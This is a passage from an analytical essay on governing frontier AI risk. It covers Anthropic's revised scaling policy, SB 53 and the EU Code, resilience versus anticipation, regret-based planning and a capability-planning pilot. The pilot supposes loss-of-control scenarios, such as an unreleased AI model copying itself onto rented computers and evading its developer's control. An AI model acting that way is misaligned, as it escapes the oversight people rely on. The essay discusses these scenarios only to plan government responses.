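A threshold matters only if the company keeps the promise attached to it. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for action, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought it might be impossible for any single developer to meet the requirements for the most capable models. For example, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic also argued that if careful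 companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do anyway from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in some situations, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

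| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good |
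| A competitor with such a model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Commercial pressure would be greatest in the last situation, which most worries people who fear a race. Anthropic would also have to decide for itself which situation it was in, often with little information about its competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company are now worth very little, and asked why others should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic, arguing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that the company won't follow.

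If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, it is better for governments to know that than to rely on a promise. But the original policy was useful partly because people believed it. A company that can withdraw a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice gives others little reason to rely on the next one. Karnofsky foresaw this difficulty in 2024, when he wrote that people should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful competitors were close to building more capable models.

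### Learning and backing out

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If nobody can know today what researchers will discover about AI, nobody can write a perfect policy for it, and a company that never revised its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned.

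Anthropic made some of its revisions because it had found that fixed tests went out of date and that exact lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. Developers are now expected to make a strong argument that a model is safe, using the best evidence available at the time. This leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet, but makes the commitment harder to check, because people may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

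The decision to drop the unilateral pause is different. The difficulty of testing was a discovery about AI, but competitors' behaviour was not, and Karnofsky and others had warned about it. When a technology is unpredictable, a company has good reason to revise which abilities it watches, how it tests for them and which safeguards it uses. Unpredictability alone is no reason to abandon the rule that the company must stop when it has no adequate safeguard. If anything, such a rule is more useful when the company can't foresee the danger.

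Timing also affects how much trust a revision deserves. If a company changes a threshold years before any model approaches it, the company looks like it has learned something. That may also be the reason when a model has just reached the threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in the same month it was deciding whether Astra was Critical. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A waiting period would make such changes easier to trust, as would a rule that the old version applies to any model already in training unless the change makes the safeguards stricter.

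Companies also need people who can keep these promises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Unlisted risks in law

Anthropic notes that governments have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, citing California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples. The two treat unlisted risks quite differently.

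As California enacted it in September 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
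- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, and review its framework at least once a year. The law doesn't require the developer to search for dangers outside the definition, which leaves out mass manipulation and harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. It also doesn't require a date by which a model might become dangerous.

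The safety chapter of the EU's Code, published in July 2025, names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signed the Code therefore had to assess manipulation even if, like OpenAI, it had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These requirements are a better way to handle familiar dangers that a company has left off its own list, but they cannot ensure that anyone will think of an entirely new one.

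Signatories to the Code also make forecasts. They define levels of risk and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level any has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These are event forecasts, so a regulator could later compare them with what happened and see which companies predict that dangerous abilities will arrive later than they do.

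California's law is a stronger answer to broken promises, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that fears a fine may therefore promise less. And for a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is little to pay for releasing a model on time.

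## Preparing for capabilities nobody has named

Companies and governments cannot design safeguards for a capability that nobody has thought of, but they can build *general resilience*, the ability to absorb, contain and recover from harms that nobody foresaw in detail. For example, a hospital can keep offline copies of its records.

Popper similarly concluded that nobody could plan a whole society in advance, because new knowledge would change it in ways the planners could not foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommended *piecemeal social engineering* instead. He thought a government should pursue one specific goal at a time, so that it can notice when a measure has bad side effects and correct it. It should also work on problems that people already agree they have, rather than on a blueprint for an ideal society.

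### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies. He contrasted *anticipation* (predicting a danger and preventing it) with *resilience* (learning from harm and recovering). He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

His main reason was that anticipation requires so much knowledge. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that people who want to prevent a harm must know what it will be, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that have many uses, such as money, knowledge, communications and competent organisations. A country with spare hospital beds can use them after an earthquake or during an epidemic without having to know in advance which is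 coming.

According to Short's review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. If they had only one of these kinds of knowledge, he favoured resilience, because a mistaken precaution can do harm and waste money. Much of AI forecasting falls into this second case. A government may be confident that AI systems will soon complete longer tasks but not know which precaution to take.

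Wildavsky also argued that people learn to handle surprises by sampling "the unknown in small doses". He pointed out that society had become safer even as new hazards kept appearing, and concluded that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far. Scientists discovered many of the "new" hazards by monitoring public health more carefully, and governments often organised the monitoring. Some of the improvement that Wildavsky credited to trial and error therefore came from anticipation.

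Short's other objection is that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to whether they were distributed fairly. When a company releases an AI model that criminals use to attack hospitals, the company collects the revenue, while the hospitals have to withstand the attacks and recover from them.

### Resilience to AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience the centre of AI policy. They reject the usual method of multiplying each outcome's probability by its value, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions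 behind them turned out to be wrong.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful however AI develops, such as more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies, which is a little too generous, since money spent on one can't be spent on another. Other proposals depend on their view that AI will resemble earlier technologies. One is to release powerful models openly, which would let more people use them for defence. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they would still do it, cautiously, and be ready to change course.

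People who disagree with them about AI can still support much of the list. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must keep up with attackers. *Radical Optionality* argues for preparing government for a broad range of scenarios, and assumes there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years.

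*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical reason for resilience. Controls on AI developers become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Even if one careful company withholds a dangerous ability, others will eventually be able to afford to develop it. The paper therefore examines how society could reduce the harm from an ability that many people already have.

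Their example is criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which prevents some of the emails. It can train staff to recognise the rest, and limit who can open the most sensitive files. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in doesn't know which to believe. All of these measures would also work against emails written by a person.

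But these measures defend against a kind of attack that somebody had already thought of. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a process that begins with identifying and forecasting risks. Much of what people call resilience is specific preparation that takes effect after a dangerous ability has spread, so it doesn't remove the need to forecast.

There is also little evidence about how well resilience measures work. Bengio and colleagues found that few people had tested them against harms from AI, and that the known funding was small. The UK AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, and a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI had $2 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, so funding for resilience could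 rise a great deal, depending on how the foundation divides the money.

Spending is low partly because the benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay. Kapoor and Narayanan add a political reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to work together, and the US government is bad at this, whereas restricting a few AI companies may take only a single presidential order. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, because a policy that depends on restricting access could fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

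### Harm that leaves no time to recover

Resilience requires people to survive the harm and have time to respond. Wildavsky had recognised this limit ten years before his book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which said that when a small error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. A disaster that kills everyone is the extreme case, but lesser harms can also be permanent. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

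Speed causes a similar problem. Suppose the damage from an attack doubles every day until someone stops it. After five days it is 32 times as large as at the start, and after ten days 1,024 times. A government that prepares to respond in five days instead of ten prevents about 97% of the damage. But if the damage doubles every hour, the attack will probably have done all the damage it can within a day or two, and the faster response will prevent almost none of it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some harms may become irreversible if nobody intervenes early.

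This objection is strong against relying on recovery but weaker against general preparation. Wildavsky's contrast combines the choice between acting before or after the harm with the separate choice between preparing for one danger or many.

| | Acts before the harm | Acts after the harm starts |
|---|---|---|
| **For one danger** | A filter that blocks questions about known pathogens | An antidote to one nerve agent |
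| **For many dangers** | Testing new models without internet access | Offline backups and spare hospital beds |

A company can keep a new model off the internet during testing, or release it to a small group first, even if nobody can predict what the model will do. These precautions delay the benefits of every model, including harmless ones, which is what Wildavsky disliked about anticipation. They are easier to justify when a mistake would be permanent.

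### Choosing by regret

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out a planning method for such situations, called *robust decision making*. Analysts test each option in many scenarios, often with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then try to improve it and test it again.

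One way to compare the options is by *regret*, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. A cautious planner can choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, even though it may not be the best option in any of them.

Suppose a government has $10 billion to protect the country against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. If it spends everything on the one kind of attack on its list, it prevents 80% of the damage from that attack and none from any other. If it spends everything on general preparation, it prevents 40% of the damage from any attack. If it splits the money equally, the specific half prevents 50% of the damage from the listed attack, and the general half prevents 30% of the remaining damage. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars, including the spending, with the regret in brackets.

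| Option | Listed attack | Unlisted attack | No attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 100 (70) | 100 (30) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| All specific | 30 (0) | 110 (40) | 10 (10) | 40 |
| All general | 70 (40) | 70 (0) | 10 (10) | 40 |
| Half and half | 45 (15) | 80 (10) | 10 (10) | 15 |

Splitting the money has by far the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best option in any of the three scenarios. The government can reach this conclusion without agreeing on how likely each attack is.

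Choosing by largest regret ignores evidence about how likely each scenario is. If the government knew that an attack was coming and had good evidence of a 90% chance that it would be the listed kind, specific preparation would have an expected cost of $38 billion, compared with $48.5 billion for the split. The answer also depends on which scenarios the planners include. If they add an unlisted attack that does $1,000 billion of damage, the largest regret for the split rises to $100 billion, while for general preparation it stays at $40 billion. Someone who wants a particular answer can often get it by adding a scenario, so planners need to set a rule for choosing scenarios before they see the results.

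### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues proposed such a rule in August 2026. They were dissatisfied with the usual ranking of risks by likelihood and impact. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government would have to be able to do in a crisis, however likely it was. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers today, who would notice? Which agency would take charge, and could it legally order the computers shut down?

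Armed forces already use this approach, called *capability-based planning*. Here "capability" means something a government can do, such as cutting off access to an AI model already in use. The pilot lists 65 such capabilities.

Its scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues divided each group using three two-way distinctions. A cyber scenario, for example, can be deliberate or accidental, the dangerous AI can be in a few hands or many, and it can act alone or need human approval. This gives eight combinations per group, or 32 in all, though the paper gives 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the more severe.

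The grid is meant to keep planners from filling the list with variations on one fear. The US government once used 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 of them involved terrorism. The grid makes planners' blind spots easier to see, but it doesn't remove them, because it can't include a distinction that nobody thought of.

For each scenario, the researchers then asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. Finally, they applied five decision rules, each with a different test for whether a capability counts in a scenario.

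| Rule | The capability counts if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

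The rules count the scenarios in which a capability passes a test. They don't compare the capability with the best alternative, as the calculation above does, so "no regret" has a looser meaning here.

Organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which organising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first, with 32%. Coordination seems to help in many crises but rarely to resolve them.

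Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers had rated. A government with 11 of those 12 might still fail, so not every bit of preparation necessarily helps.

These results are very tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. A full set of ratings for all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments. They also gave every scenario equal weight, and acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can use the method than that a government should follow its ranking.

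### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When Covid-19 arrived, the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found that the strategy was outdated, hard to adapt and had never been properly tested. The government neither applied nor adapted it, and eventually abandoned it. By one estimate, about 230,000 people in Britain died of the disease.

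The inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", The National (2024) reported, and another coronavirus had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003. Planners could have added a coronavirus pandemic to the list without predicting the new virus in detail. Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that people without symptoms could spread the disease, which the plans had missed. Planning for several imaginary diseases, including some that spread that way, might have prompted officials to ask how they would find infected people who felt well.

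The failure is good evidence against preparing for a single disease, but it doesn't show how well general resilience would have worked, because Britain had not built much of it. Some preparations for influenza, such as laboratories, protective equipment and people trained to trace infections, also help against a coronavirus, but flu drugs do not. The inquiry recommended a nationwide exercise at least every three years, which would help show which preparations work when officials face a disease they did not expect.

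### A signature scheme that failed early

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Future quantum computers could break the signatures in common use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes one candidate, HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's selection.

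On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme. Claude Mythos Preview had found it with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find a secret key hidden in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The attacker works on blocks of the lattice, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the blocks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size required, and withdrew the scheme the next day. Halving the block size roughly halves the exponent, so an attack that would have taken 2^128 steps would take about 2^64.

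Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the discovery harmed no users. NIST had other candidates, had already standardised different quantum-resistant signatures in 2024, and had given people time to attack HAWK before anyone relied on it. This is a good example of general preparation, because it worked against a discovery whose content nobody had forecast and did not require NIST to suspect HAWK in particular.

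It was also an easy test because banks and phone makers had not yet adopted HAWK. If they had, they would have had to replace it in every device while attackers tried to forge signatures. Even quickly replacing a broken encryption scheme would not repair all the damage, because an attacker can store encrypted messages for years and read them when someone finds a weakness.

Keeping several candidates helps only if they don't all fail together. Short makes this point about backup systems in general. If two schemes each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If half of each scheme's risk comes from a shared weakness, that chance rises to just over 5%. A better method of attacking lattices might weaken several schemes at once, so schemes that rely on different mathematics are worth keeping, even if they are slower.

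### Finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations. They use the model to look for flaws in their software, and try to repair them before attackers get a model that is equally good at hacking. Like NIST's contest, the programme does not require anyone to know in advance where the weaknesses are.

The history of security tools gives some reason for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see which ones make it crash. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that some earlier changes gave attackers a temporary advantage, and that schools, hospitals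 and power grids are still poorly defended. They call Glasswing important but insufficient.

Finding a software flaw makes people safer only after somebody writes a repair, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and gets users to install it. Suppose AI finds 500 flaws a month and the software's maintainers can repair 100. The backlog grows by 400 a month, and a better flaw-finding model would only make it grow faster. AI can also write repairs, but the maintainers still have to check them.

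Defenders are also short of time. Kapoor and Narayanan note that freely downloadable models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview gives defenders only a brief head start. To use it well, they need the kind of general resource Wildavsky described, here enough skilled people to repair whatever flaws turn up.

### When specific preparation is worth more

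A simple model can show how the choice between specific and general preparation depends on forecasting. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a harmful event is coming, and q is the probability that it is a danger you have specifically prepared for. If it is, specific preparation removes a share s of the harm. If it isn't, specific preparation removes nothing. General preparation costs the same and removes a share g of the harm in either case. Specific preparation is better when

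q × s > g.

If specific preparation is 80% effective against a danger on the list, and general resilience is 30% effective against any danger, specific preparation is better when the chance that the next danger is on the list is above 37.5%. A government that is good at listing dangers should therefore spend more on preparing for those dangers, while one that is often surprised should spend more on general resilience.

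Some measures prepare for both listed and unlisted dangers. A laboratory that can quickly develop tests for a listed virus can also develop them for a new one, though perhaps less well. Suppose a dual-purpose measure removes 60% of the harm from a listed danger and 25% from an unlisted one. This table gives the expected share of harm that each kind of preparation removes.

| Probability that the danger is on the list (q) | Specific | General | Dual-purpose |
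|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 30% | 28.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 30% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 56% | 30% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 72% | 30% | 56.5% |

The dual-purpose measure is best when q is between about 14% and 56%, and it is never much worse than general preparation, which makes it useful when people disagree about q. *Managing Extraordinary Risks* (Helm, 2018) recommends a similar mixture for unfamiliar threats, with specific controls where their benefits justify the cost and resilience throughout an organisation.

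The Good-Turing estimate can be used to estimate q roughly. In the invented list of AI incidents earlier, it gave a 12.5% chance that the next incident would be of a new kind, so q would be 87.5% for an organisation that had prepared for every known kind. Specific preparation would then remove 70% of the harm, compared with 30% for general preparation. But this assumes that all incidents are equally harmful. If a new kind of incident does ten times as much harm on average, because nobody is ready for it, the listed kinds cause only 41% of the expected harm. Specific preparation would then remove 33%, hardly more than general preparation.

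A long list can also be misleading, because preparing for each danger costs money. If a government lists ten equally likely dangers but can afford to prepare for only one, q is at most 10%, even if the list is complete. Britain's q was low because it had planned for only one of several diseases it could have named.

The comparison changes when much of the harm is irreversible. Suppose 80% of the harm is permanent or happens before anyone can respond, and general preparation only helps people recover. General preparation can then remove 30% of the remaining 20%, which is 6% of the total. Specific preparation that prevents the harm is better whenever q is above 7.5%. But with a q of 20%, it removes only 16% of the expected harm, so neither choice offers much protection. A general precaution that acts earlier, such as isolating new models during tests, would be better than both at the same cost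 if it removed more than 16%.

People know least about the number g. A company can measure part of s by asking experts to attack a safeguard and counting how often they get through. It is much harder to test a government's response to a danger that nobody has described. Surprise exercises are probably the best substitute. The organisers keep the emergency secret from the people who must respond, so the responders' performance gives some indication of how they would handle a real surprise.
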